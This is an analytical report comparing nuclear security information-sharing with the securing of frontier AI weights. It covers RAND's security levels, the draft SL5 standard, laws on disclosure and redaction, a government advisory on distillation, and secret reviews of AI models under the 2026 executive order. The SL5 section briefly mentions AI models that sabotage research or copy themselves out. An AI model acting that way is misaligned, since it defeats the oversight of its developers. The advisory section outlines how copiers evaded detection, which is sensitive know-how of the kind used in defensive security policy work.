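The nuclear industry built its safety system after operators at one plant received no warning about a mistake made at another. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut off emergency cooling water. They found the open valve in time, and the reactor was running at low power, so the fuel was unharmed. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor wanted to warn its other customers, but no warning had gone out by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators there made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

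American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Operators from around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident.

If a pump fails at one plant because a seal has hardened with age, the plant works out the cause and reports it to a shared database. Analysts at INPO or WANO look for similar failures, and if the problem seems serious, they send other plants a report with recommended checks. Those plants inspect their pumps and replace any bad seals. Later, a review team that includes staff from other plants visits each plant and asks what it did about the report. Regulators run a parallel system. US plants must report significant events to the NRC, which publishes most of the reports and alerts other plants.

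INPO and WANO keep their reviews of individual plants confidential, partly so that staff will be frank with visitors from other companies. Safety lessons therefore spread widely among plants even though much of the material isn't public. In principle, security managers could share lessons confidentially in the same way.

### What plants share about security

WANO covers safety and reliability but not security, so plants learn security lessons from each other mostly through governments. A US plant reports a security event to the NRC, which decides what to tell other plants. In a March 2005 report to Congress, the NRC described how it had used security inspections and a classified research program to write guidance for power reactors (NRC 2005). That February, it held a workshop on protecting spent fuel pools and sent plants its recommendations. The plants had until the end of May to respond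 and until the end of August to put any additional measures in place.

That is fairly quick, and it shows that secrecy does not stop lessons from spreading. But the plants learn what the regulator has concluded, which may not include what happened elsewhere or why. Abroad, governments can report lost and stolen material to the IAEA's confidential Incident and Trafficking Database, so there too information passes between sites through officials.

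| Step | Safety fault | Security weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The plant reports it | To the regulator and industry bodies | To the regulator |
| Someone looks for similar cases | Analysts at the regulator, INPO and WANO | Officials with access to the restricted reports |
| Other plants hear about it | Through event reports and recommended checks | Through the regulator's guidance, often for a few cleared people |
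| Outsiders check the repair | Inspectors and staff from other plants | Inspectors and, in some countries, invited foreign experts |
| The public learns | Often what happened, though not what peer reviewers thought | Often only a count or a rating |

Rules that keep security weaknesses secret can also cover the repairs. The NRC's *Task Force Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information* (Cyr and Reyes, 2005) described Safeguards Information as including weaknesses that a plant has not yet corrected. A corrected weakness seems to fall outside that part of the definition. But the category also includes improvements to the security system, so a plant might be free to describe a weakness it has corrected but not how it corrected it.

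The task force also found that if a document contained some sensitive information, NRC staff usually kept the whole document out of the agency's public library. They separated the harmless parts only when someone filed a freedom of information request, and researchers can hardly request a report they don't know exists.

Security warnings call for more caution than safety warnings because an attacker can use them before every plant has acted. To compare the risks of secrecy and sharing, suppose that 20 plants use the same faulty door lock and one of them discovers the fault. If each of the other 19 has a 10 percent chance per year of discovering it independently, about 14 will still have the fault after three years (19 × 0.9³ ≈ 13.9). If the regulator instead tells four cleared people at each of those 19 plants, 76 more people will know. The chance of any leak is below 1 percent if each of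 them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the information.

With these invented figures, telling the other plants is clearly better if they can replace the locks within a week. The choice is harder if replacement takes two years, though a plant that knows about a bad lock can at least put a guard beside it.

### The spent fuel study

Used reactor fuel has to cool in a pool of water for about five years before operators can move it to dry casks of steel and concrete. After the September 11 attacks, independent scientists argued in a journal published at Princeton that an enemy could drain a pool and start a fire "significantly worse than Chernobyl". Congress directed the NRC to commission a classified National Academy of Sciences study of the risks of pools and the possible advantages of casks.

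The Academy's committee had 15 members, including a former NRC division director, and spent six months gathering and analyzing data, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. It gave Congress its classified report in July 2004. The NRC then disagreed with the committee about its conclusions and about how much of the report the public could read.

The first disagreement was partly about method. The committee studied "maximum credible scenarios", the most damaging physically realistic attacks of each type, including those that would take great skill or luck. The NRC preferred scenarios based on past attacks and on its judgment of what terrorists might do. It thought the committee's approach would waste effort on unrealistic cases and confuse the public. The committee wanted to know how bad an attack could be, which is useful for planning a response even when the attack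 is unlikely.

The second disagreement began in November 2004, when the Academy sent the NRC a draft for public release. Wald (2005) reported in the New York Times article *Agencies Fight Over Report on Sensitive Atomic Wastes* that an NRC official called the problem "aggregation". The draft contained no secret facts, but a reader could supposedly combine its contents into something useful for an attack. Courts accept a version of this argument in limited circumstances, and it is reasonable in principle. A site map and a staff timetable might each be harmless, but together they could show when a door is unattended. The argument is hard to answer, though, because the objector doesn't have to identify any sentence as dangerous.

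In March 2005 the Academy took the unusual step of sending members of Congress its own version of the report, which omitted the classified information but kept some sensitive material. On March 14, NRC chairman Nils Diaz wrote to congressional leaders that some of the committee's scenarios were unreasonable and some of its recommendations lacked a sound technical basis. He cited as an example a finding that moving fuel from pools to casks earlier "would be prudent".

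The committee had been more cautious. According to the report that the NRC enclosed with the letter, the committee wrote that the agency "might determine" this for some plants after studying each one. E. William Colglazier, the Academy's executive officer, told Wald that the NRC's description was incomplete and therefore less than accurate. One of the study's authors and two of its peer reviewers agreed, but said they couldn't discuss the contents because the study was still classified. Frank von Hippel, a co-author of the Princeton paper who had reviewed the study, thought the committee had not gone nearly far enough in urging dry storage. For several weeks, the committee could not properly defend its study against the NRC's public criticism.

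The Academy released a public version on April 6, and NRC (2005) announced the same day that the two sides had agreed on it. But Ed Markey, then a Democratic congressman, said in a statement from his office, *NRC Permits Release of Security Study on Nuclear Spent Fuel* (2005), that the agency had finally withdrawn its "unreasonable objections".

The changes seem to have been small. Diaz (2005) told a member of Congress that the published version contained the "vast majority" of the information in the version the NRC reviewed before publication. The book edition, the National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006), includes every finding and recommendation from the classified report, some slightly reworded.

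One of those findings, 3B, shows how quickly the NRC changed its position. In its March report to Congress, the agency put the text of 3B in a secret attachment, although its public comment shows that the finding concerned a fire in the fuel's metal cladding. Three weeks later, some version of the finding was public, and the trade press was reporting the committee's unanimous conclusion that draining a pool might start such a fire and release large amounts of radioactive material. The rewording may have removed a detail that would have helped an attacker, but without the original, readers can't tell whether the five months of negotiation achieved that or only delayed the warning.

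The NRC's task force concluded from the dispute that the agency and outside experts should agree in advance on who controls publication. It suggested that a contract could let the agency withhold payment if the experts broke the terms. Clear terms would probably prevent another long dispute, but they could also give a regulator more control over a study that criticizes it.

### What the committee found about sharing

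The committee repeatedly encountered secrecy, though it had not set out to study the subject. Industry representatives complained that information flowed mainly from the industry to the NRC. A chapter of the public report, the National Academies' *Implementation Issues*, describes two cases in which the committee saw the results firsthand.

In one case, Sandia National Laboratories, a government laboratory, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) were separately studying what would happen if an aircraft hit a power plant, Sandia for the NRC and EPRI for the industry. Sandia had results from physical tests that would have helped EPRI check its computer models, but classification rules kept EPRI from seeing them. When EPRI finished, the NRC declared EPRI's work to be Safeguards Information, and some of the EPRI analysts who had produced the results lost access to them.

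The plant owner Entergy had a similar problem. Its analysts were studying spent fuel pools with methods much like Sandia's and wanted to compare results. Sandia's analysts couldn't talk to them, again because of classification, and NRC staff gave Entergy little or no guidance on whether its results were realistic. In both cases, technical experts on the defending side were trying to solve the same problem.

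A National Research Council committee concluded that security restrictions "are hindering progress" in dealing with possible weaknesses in spent fuel storage. It thought the restrictions made technical analyses harder to review, weakened industry support for improvements and could undermine confidence in those improvements. The committee itself could not get some information, including information on the design basis threat.

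The committee suggested that the NRC could tell the industry about specific weaknesses and ways to reduce the damage without explaining how to carry out an attack. The NRC could also tell the public, in general terms, what kinds of threat it was considering and what steps it was taking. The committee's formal recommendation covered only plant operators and cask vendors, although the committee also wanted more constructive contact with the public and independent analysts.

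The NRC agreed that it should share more and described what it had already done. It had arranged clearances for three to five people at each operating reactor site and for some managers at the industry's trade group. These people could read classified information but not store or send it, so the NRC kept the documents in its inspectors' offices at the plants. Four cask vendors were to receive edited versions of the security assessments, each covering only the vendor's own design. A vendor could learn about a weakness in its cask, but not whether a competitor had already solved the same problem.

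The committee's conclusion rests largely on what people told it, and plant owners had an interest in seeing analyses that could lead to expensive requirements. Several NRC staff members privately expressed the same frustration, and their accounts are stronger evidence because they had no such interest. The committee also noted that the NRC had not finished its own studies of spent fuel more than three years after September 11, but it did not know why. The committee therefore documented lost opportunities to compare work, but it did not show how much sooner those comparisons would have made any plant safer.

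### Sharing practice without secrets

The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), a non-governmental organization in Vienna, tries to spread useful experience without handling secrets. It was founded in 2008, partly to fill the gap that WANO leaves. WINS brings security professionals together to exchange good practice, publishes guides and runs an online academy that offers certificates. One of its first guides, from 2010, covers threats from insiders. It also provides questionnaires for organizations to assess their own security culture.

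Sharing lessons with the sensitive details removed works best for problems common to many sites. A manager can explain how to get staff to report a colleague's odd behavior without revealing where the cameras are. It works less well when the lesson is that a particular sensor fails under particular conditions, because removing the sensitive details would remove the lesson too.

There is some evidence that WINS changes security practices. *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, a paper written around 2020 by Bunn, Holgate and colleagues, cites WINS's 2018 annual report, in which 82 percent of participants said they had changed their security practices as a result of its activities. But the figure comes from WINS itself, covers only people who chose to take part, and doesn't show whether the changes improved security.

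Bunn and colleagues want the next revision of the IAEA's recommendations to make such exchanges more routine. Under their proposal, countries with several nuclear sites would organize reviews between those sites, and countries that trust each other would review each other's facilities. Governments would exchange non-sensitive threat information and publicly review incidents and repairs without revealing details that could help an attacker. The peer reviews of sites would be repeated so that visitors could check whether a site had fixed the problems earlier visitors found.

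They would also change how sites test their security, so that testers use real threat information to try to defeat the protection and do not report to the people who manage it. In its 2026 paper, NTI supports this and proposes that states systematically collect operating experience, much as the safety system does.

Under NTI's suggested wording on tests, a site would feed the results back into its own protection system and report significant problems to the authorities as they require, but the wording doesn't provide for sharing the lessons with other sites. Regular reviews between sites would probably do more to spread them, because reviewers would take what they learned back to their own sites.

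Lackner's *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, a 2025 paper for NTI's dialogue on nuclear security, is more cautious. It proposes adding a sentence on the value of international advisory missions but no wider system for sharing experience. Lackner argues that states would adopt a few changes faster than many, and she would put the details in lower-level guides, which the IAEA can update more often. Her approach is easier to get adopted, but a state that ignores the one sentence on missions in the main recommendations is unlikely to be persuaded by a longer guide.

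### Classification, embarrassment or rare attacks?

Secrecy rules are only one possible reason plants share so little about security. Companies and regulators may also want to hide embarrassing failures, or there may be too few attacks to learn from.

The rarity of attacks is the easiest explanation to test against the spent fuel study. EPRI and Sandia were comparing models and test results, so they had plenty to discuss even without an attack. Routine oversight also produces useful material, including the inspection findings and security events that the American and Canadian regulators count each year. But with so few successful attacks, it is hard to prove that sharing reduces them. Rarity may also make security less urgent to managers who face equipment faults every week.

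Facilities do seem to learn from dramatic incidents when they hear about them. Bunn and colleagues cite a 2014 survey that identified foreign security incidents as a key driver of improvements. After the sabotage at Doel-4, Belgium required more cameras and made wider use of rules against working alone in sensitive areas. In 2019 it hosted an international meeting on insider threats with representatives from dozens of countries.

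Classification mattered in the EPRI and Entergy cases because it kept Sandia's analysts from talking to either company. The NRC blamed national policy for its difficulties with classified information and said it had moved quickly where it controlled the rules. Its explanation for the difficulties is plausible, because power plant security before 2001 had mostly involved Safeguards Information, so few people in the industry had the clearances they suddenly needed.

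At least part of the delay in sharing Safeguards Information came from how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used its discretion. Nobody needed a formal security clearance to read the information at the time. According to a footnote in the public report, a reader needed only good character and a need to know, which the NRC judged. Yet the EPRI analysts lost access to their own work, and in March 2005 the NRC was still issuing the orders that would let cask vendors hold such information. The committee found that NRC staff were willing to share but had trouble getting permission from upper management.

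It is harder to tell whether the NRC was acting out of embarrassment or caution. It had publicly rejected some of the committee's conclusions while negotiating over what the committee could publish, so it had a motive to delay. But it also agreed to release findings that criticized it, and its March report had already quoted the finding about restrictions on sharing. Comparing the November draft with the April version would provide good evidence, but the public has only the April version. The comparison would support the NRC's explanation if the cuts mostly removed details of attacks, and Markey's if they mostly removed criticism.

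The safety system also suggests that embarrassment alone does not explain why facilities share so little about security. A reactor fault can be humiliating and expensive, yet operators report faults to each other because INPO and WANO keep the discussion among peers. Security managers could use the same protection if the rules allowed them to talk to each other, though no public study seems to have tested whether they would.

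The most useful missing figure is how long a security repair takes to reach other plants. A regulator could record when one plant first discovered a weakness and when the last affected plant corrected it, then publish the average delay for each year. Researchers could then compare security repairs with safety repairs, and the regulator would not have to name a plant or describe a weakness.

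## What is already public about how frontier AI should be secured?

Governments wrote the public rules for nuclear security but kept the assumed attacker's strength secret. People outside government wrote much of the public guidance on securing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of their time, and they included the assumed attacker's strength. Most of this work concerns theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The developer may not notice the theft, because the original weights stay in place.

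### RAND's scale

The common vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organization RAND (2024). RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, including senior staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists in information security. It sorted attackers into five classes, collected 38 ways to steal model weights, and asked the experts how feasible each was for each class. It then matched protective measures to their answers and grouped the measures into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attackers in the corresponding class.

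| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Some of the added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider threat program |
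| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network |

The 38 routes range from unpatched software and bribed employees to an armed break-in and a military takeover. RAND included a route if it found a real case or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge. It also included a few because several experts reported real cases for which there is no public evidence. The public report therefore includes some knowledge from secret work without the details, much as officials condense intelligence into a DBT.

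RAND's classes resemble the IAEA's model DBT, but RAND published actual numbers where the IAEA form says "Insert a number". RAND could do this partly because the classes describe attackers that any AI company might face and reveal no company's defenses. A state planning a billion-dollar operation also already knows that such operations exist. A thief would learn more from knowing which security level a particular company has reached, since a company at SL3 would probably not stop a capable state.

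But RAND describes five attackers without choosing which one a company must defeat. It says its levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". RAND leaves that choice to companies and governments, and in nuclear regulation this choice was the part that took judgment and provoked disputes.

The way RAND built its attacker classes also conflicts with the IAEA guide. The third class includes criminal hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees, and RAND scored each attack route according to whichever of them would be best at it. This produces an imaginary attacker with the best skills of the whole class. RAND grouped these attackers because defending against any of them takes a similar investment. That is reasonable for a rough scale, but if a regulator made SL3 a legal duty, companies could have to pay for defenses against a combination of skills that no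 real group has.

RAND also includes, as its fifth class, the attackers that the NRC excludes because private guards could not reasonably defeat them. Its scale does not settle where a company's responsibility ends and the state's begins. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not possible at the time and would probably require help from the national security community. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that only government has the authority and capabilities that SL5 needs. It adds that companies have little reason to pay for SL5, because each further layer costs more while much of the benefit goes to society.

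A company that reached a security level would still run some risk. At SL4, for example, RAND claims only that a system can likely stop "most" standard operations of the corresponding class. Suppose a company has a 95 percent chance of stopping each such operation and faces ten a year (both figures are invented). If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which leaves about a 40 percent chance each year that at least one theft succeeds.

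The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the fifth class of attacker. RAND warns that the public record understates state operations because most never become public. The public scale is therefore weakest for state attackers, about whom intelligence agencies presumably know much more than they publish.

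The scale includes some secrecy. One SL4 measure is to designate the sensitive details of the system that protects the weights. RAND also accepts that companies hold information about their threats and defenses that they cannot responsibly share. But it objects to keeping the whole matter inside the company, because one security team's unusual view of the threat could affect many people outside it.

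The 2024 scale covers only weights. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the approach to the techniques and design knowledge that improve models, with 44 attack routes and five more levels. An employee can reveal an insight in a short conversation, while copying weights may take a thief a fast connection and a lot of time. RAND again calls its framework descriptive rather than prescriptive.

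### A public standard for the strongest attacker

The SL5 Task Force has started to turn the top of RAND's scale into specifications. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out as version 0.1 in March. It assumes an attack operation as large as those in RAND's fifth class, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and access that a state has developed over decades. Its main example of a company that would need SL5 is one close to fully automating AI research.

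The task force is a nonprofit, and its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. The draft's acknowledgments list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, with a note that a listing does not mean endorsement. Companies that the standard will cover therefore helped to write it, as NEI helped to shape the American DBT. Unlike with the DBT, anyone can read this draft, including its description of the assumed attacker, and send comments.

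Most of the document is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a public catalog of security controls that the US government uses for its own systems. The catalog contains blanks for each organization to fill in, and the overlay fills some of them for an AI company. For example, one control restricts who may enter a facility without an escort but lets the organization choose the required clearance. The overlay specifies the highest of five private vetting tiers and also requires two authorized people to be present at all times. The draft's building requirements borrow from the published rules for rooms where US agencies handle intelligence secrets.

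Under the draft, the weights stay in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave has a physical limit on outgoing data, so that a thief who defeats every other measure still cannot copy the weights quickly. The draft does not yet give the limit, though the protection depends heavily on it. If the weights were 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits (an invented size), a thief could copy them in less than two days at 100 million bits per second, but would need about 185 days at 1 million bits per second. The slower rate would give guards much longer to notice.

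This figure might be fairly safe to publish, unlike the number of attackers in a DBT, because a thief who learns the speed limit cannot make the connection faster. The thief could still plan around the limit, perhaps by copying slowly enough to look like normal traffic.

Thiergart and colleagues concentrated on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialized chips. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. They left several matters for later versions:

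- how the overlay fits with the existing US baselines for secret government systems
- measures aimed specifically at an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out
- whether private background checks are good enough, or whether government has to vet staff
- whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned
- whether long-distance links between sites can be safe from a state

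Perhaps the most important open question is who should verify a facility's security. Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies its facilities, as if a nuclear licensee approved its own security plan. The authors ask whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### What companies have promised

Neither RAND's security levels nor the SL5 draft is binding. The closest thing to an obligation used to be a developer's own published policy on the security it intends to have before its models reach certain capabilities.

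Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, uses RAND's scale most directly. It recommends security at roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. An outsider who knows RAND's report can work out which attackers the company has in mind. But the framework only recommends these levels, partly because one company's security does little good if a rival with a similar model leaves its weights exposed.

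OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires security controls for models that reach its "High" capability threshold. It describes the controls by area, such as access management, supply chains and layered defense, but does not choose one of RAND's levels. Readers can learn what kinds of controls OpenAI intends to use, but not how strong an attacker those controls should stop. Britain's public nuclear principles give outsiders a similar level of detail.

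When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security in May 2025, it said the measures were not intended to stop sophisticated insiders. It now publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the security of model weights and describes changes to how the policy treats redactions, so the company has had to decide what to make public.

Anthropic also keeps a public roadmap of safety goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one that the company has finished. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. It declared the goal complete in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounty results. The goal concerned misuse rather than theft, but the record is a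 useful model because outsiders can check the claimed result against the original wording. They still depend on Anthropic for the comparison between the automated system and the bounty results.

### What the law makes developers publish

California made some of these voluntary documents mandatory. Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most fully to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

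Unlike 10 CFR 73.1, the law does not set a minimum attacker that developers must defend against. A developer could satisfy this part of the law by honestly describing modest security. Because a California developer must follow what it publishes, it also has a reason to promise less or to use vaguer terms.

Under SB 53 as enacted, a developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. It has no general duty to file the full text with the state. The attorney general could presumably demand the text in an investigation, but no official has to read the redacted passages before a problem arises.

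The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a stronger rule. It let developers redact the public version of their protocols, including details of their defenses, to protect public safety, trade secrets, or the privacy of employees and customers, or to withhold information that state or federal law keeps confidential or otherwise controls. But the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could, on request, see the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required.

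Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely follows California's text on what developers publish and redact. The June 2025 text is still a good example of pairing a public document with a fuller version for cleared reviewers, as the NRC does with its annual security report to Congress.

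The European Union comes closest to specifying which attackers AI developers must defend against. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signatories must define a "Security Goal" that names the threat actors their protections are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. In setting this goal, they must consider their models' current and expected capabilities.

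In nuclear terms, each signatory writes its own DBT above a public minimum. The minimum is more specific than California's because a company cannot leave out insiders, but it gives no numbers and largely lets the company decide how to treat state attackers. The code also distinguishes more clearly than California does between what the regulator sees and what the public sees. Signatories give the EU's AI Office an unredacted framework. They publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove anything that would weaken their protection or reveal sensitive commercial information.

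| | Who chooses the attacker | What a developer may withhold from the public | Who receives the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Trade secrets; matters of cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything the law requires it to withhold | No official as a matter of course |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | The developer | Trade secrets; matters of public safety or personal privacy; information that the law keeps confidential or controls | Two state offices on request, less what federal law withholds |
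| EU code of practice | The developer, above a general minimum | Details that would weaken protection; sensitive commercial information | The AI Office |

Trade secrets appear in some form in all three rules, a difference from the nuclear reasons for secrecy. An AI company may withhold a security detail because a competitor or an attacker could use it, and the public cannot tell which reason applied unless the company explains.

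### How well developers meet the scale

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. The companies could probably keep out many criminals, but not skilled hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

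Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious objection, because outsiders can't check many of the SL3 measures. For example, they can't see how many employees are allowed to access the weights or whether the company's alarms work. The reviewers could have rated the company too low by missing a measure, or too high by counting one that fails in practice.

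According to Faisal, Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met that standard and that it was investing heavily to reach it. RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, so the exclusion of sophisticated insiders may help explain why a reviewer would place Anthropic just below that level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an earlier commentary, also described frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3.

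The rating is plausible, but outsiders have little more than the number to judge it by. It resembles the word "satisfactory" in Canada's reports on nuclear plants, except that readers can look up what SL3 means. They still can't tell whether a company fell short on one measure or twenty, or whether two companies with the same rating share a weakness.

Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that to improve security, the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict employees' access. Those steps could slow the development of new models, so a company that took them when its competitors did not might fall behind. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required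 to".

Rosen also argued that the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments. A security team can learn from RAND's classes that a state might spend $10 million, but not which group is currently trying to recruit one of its engineers. A nuclear licensee at least receives a DBT that officials built from intelligence.

### A threat that the government published

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an unusually specific warning about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing it to American models on a huge scale and in breach of the owners' terms, and said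 the Chinese government probably knew.

The advisory describes how the companies sent millions of requests through cloud providers, resellers and a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. They shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. They also checked the answers for signs that the American company had tampered with them.

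Distillation is one of RAND's 38 routes, but it largely bypasses the protection that the higher levels add. A company could keep its weights in an isolated enclave behind eight layers of security, and paying customers could still copy some of the model's abilities. RAND's SL3 limits how many answers one set of credentials can obtain, but this does little against someone who spreads requests over thousands of accounts. The agencies therefore recommended that model developers, cloud providers and resellers compare what they see.

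They also recommended watching for suspicious patterns of use and subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers. Publishing the last suggestion has a drawback, since the Chinese companies now know to expect it, but according to the advisory they were already testing for it. The summary names patterns to look for, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, but gives no thresholds, so a copier can't tell from it how much to slow down to avoid detection. The description of the attacker in 10 CFR 73.1 is similarly general, although the advisory also names the attackers.

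The agencies probably found this threat easier to publish than a plan to bribe an engineer. Much of the evidence would be in the American companies' own records of requests, so disclosing the threat need not have exposed an informant. The many companies that could help detect the copying also had to know about it, and most of their staff have no security clearance.

Publication also let outsiders check the government's work. According to the advisory, DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The agencies may simply have been careless with the dates, and the error does not disprove the broader accusation. If the assessment had been classified, only the few people with access could have noticed the error.

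## What has the United States kept secret about its reviews of AI models?

The agencies behind the distillation warning have revealed much less about how the government examines American companies' models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for officials to test the most capable models before release. The order is public, but the tests, the rules of the review and the results remain secret.

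Nuclear regulators check how well a licensee protects a site, while the order concerns what a model could do to other people's computers if someone used it for hacking. Whether a model falls under the order depends on its hacking skills, not on how well the company guards its weights. Nuclear regulation is therefore a useful comparison for government secrecy, but not for the government's goals.

### What the order contains

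Only the third section of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals with reviewing models. It gave officials 60 days to do two things.

They had to develop "a classified benchmarking process", a standard set of secret tests, to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves that determination to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and eavesdropping, and the director must consult other officials.

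The other task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, which may happen well before the public release. Press accounts often shorten this to 30 days before release.

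The order says that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the president could not have imposed such a requirement without authority from an existing or new statute. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged a model cannot sue under the order.

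The order's text does not define "covered frontier model" or exempt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, although some summaries say it does both. Both claims seem to come from accounts of the framework, which officials wrote after the order. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, people briefed at the White House said the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who separately described the exemption for open models. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

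The exemption could change which models officials see. Suppose two models get the same score, above the threshold, and the developer of one plans to publish its weights. The order's text could cover both models, but the framework as reported would cover only the closed one, even though nobody can recall weights after publication. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models were still less capable than the best American ones. That alone does not explain the exemption, because a threshold based on capability would already leave out weaker models.

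### Classified, withheld and unreported

Only part of the system is classified, though reports often describe all of it that way. The order applies the word "classified" to the benchmarking process. The threshold is classified too, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The order itself seems slightly less strict, since it does not expressly forbid a public description of the threshold.

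The AI framework is unclassified, but the White House has not released it. Officials finished it by the August deadline, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. One official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

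Even those companies were essentially relying on memory of the framework, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9. The White House had shown it to them at a meeting in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it. One person described the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

Some of what sources told Axios about the framework sounds harmless to publish. Officials would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. Several agencies would take part in the review, and companies should submit versions close to the ones they plan to release. The storage rules are the part of the system most like physical protection, because they protect the model itself. A spy would gain little from learning that the government keeps access logs, but would gain more from learning where the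 servers are.

The White House had not released the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unreleased on October 13, when Conner discussed it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) for the legal site Lawfare. News coverage through December 6 mentions no release.

Officials have also published no regular account of the reviews. The order does not require them to disclose which models they examined, how long they took or what they decided. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, to stop publishing its assessments of models (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

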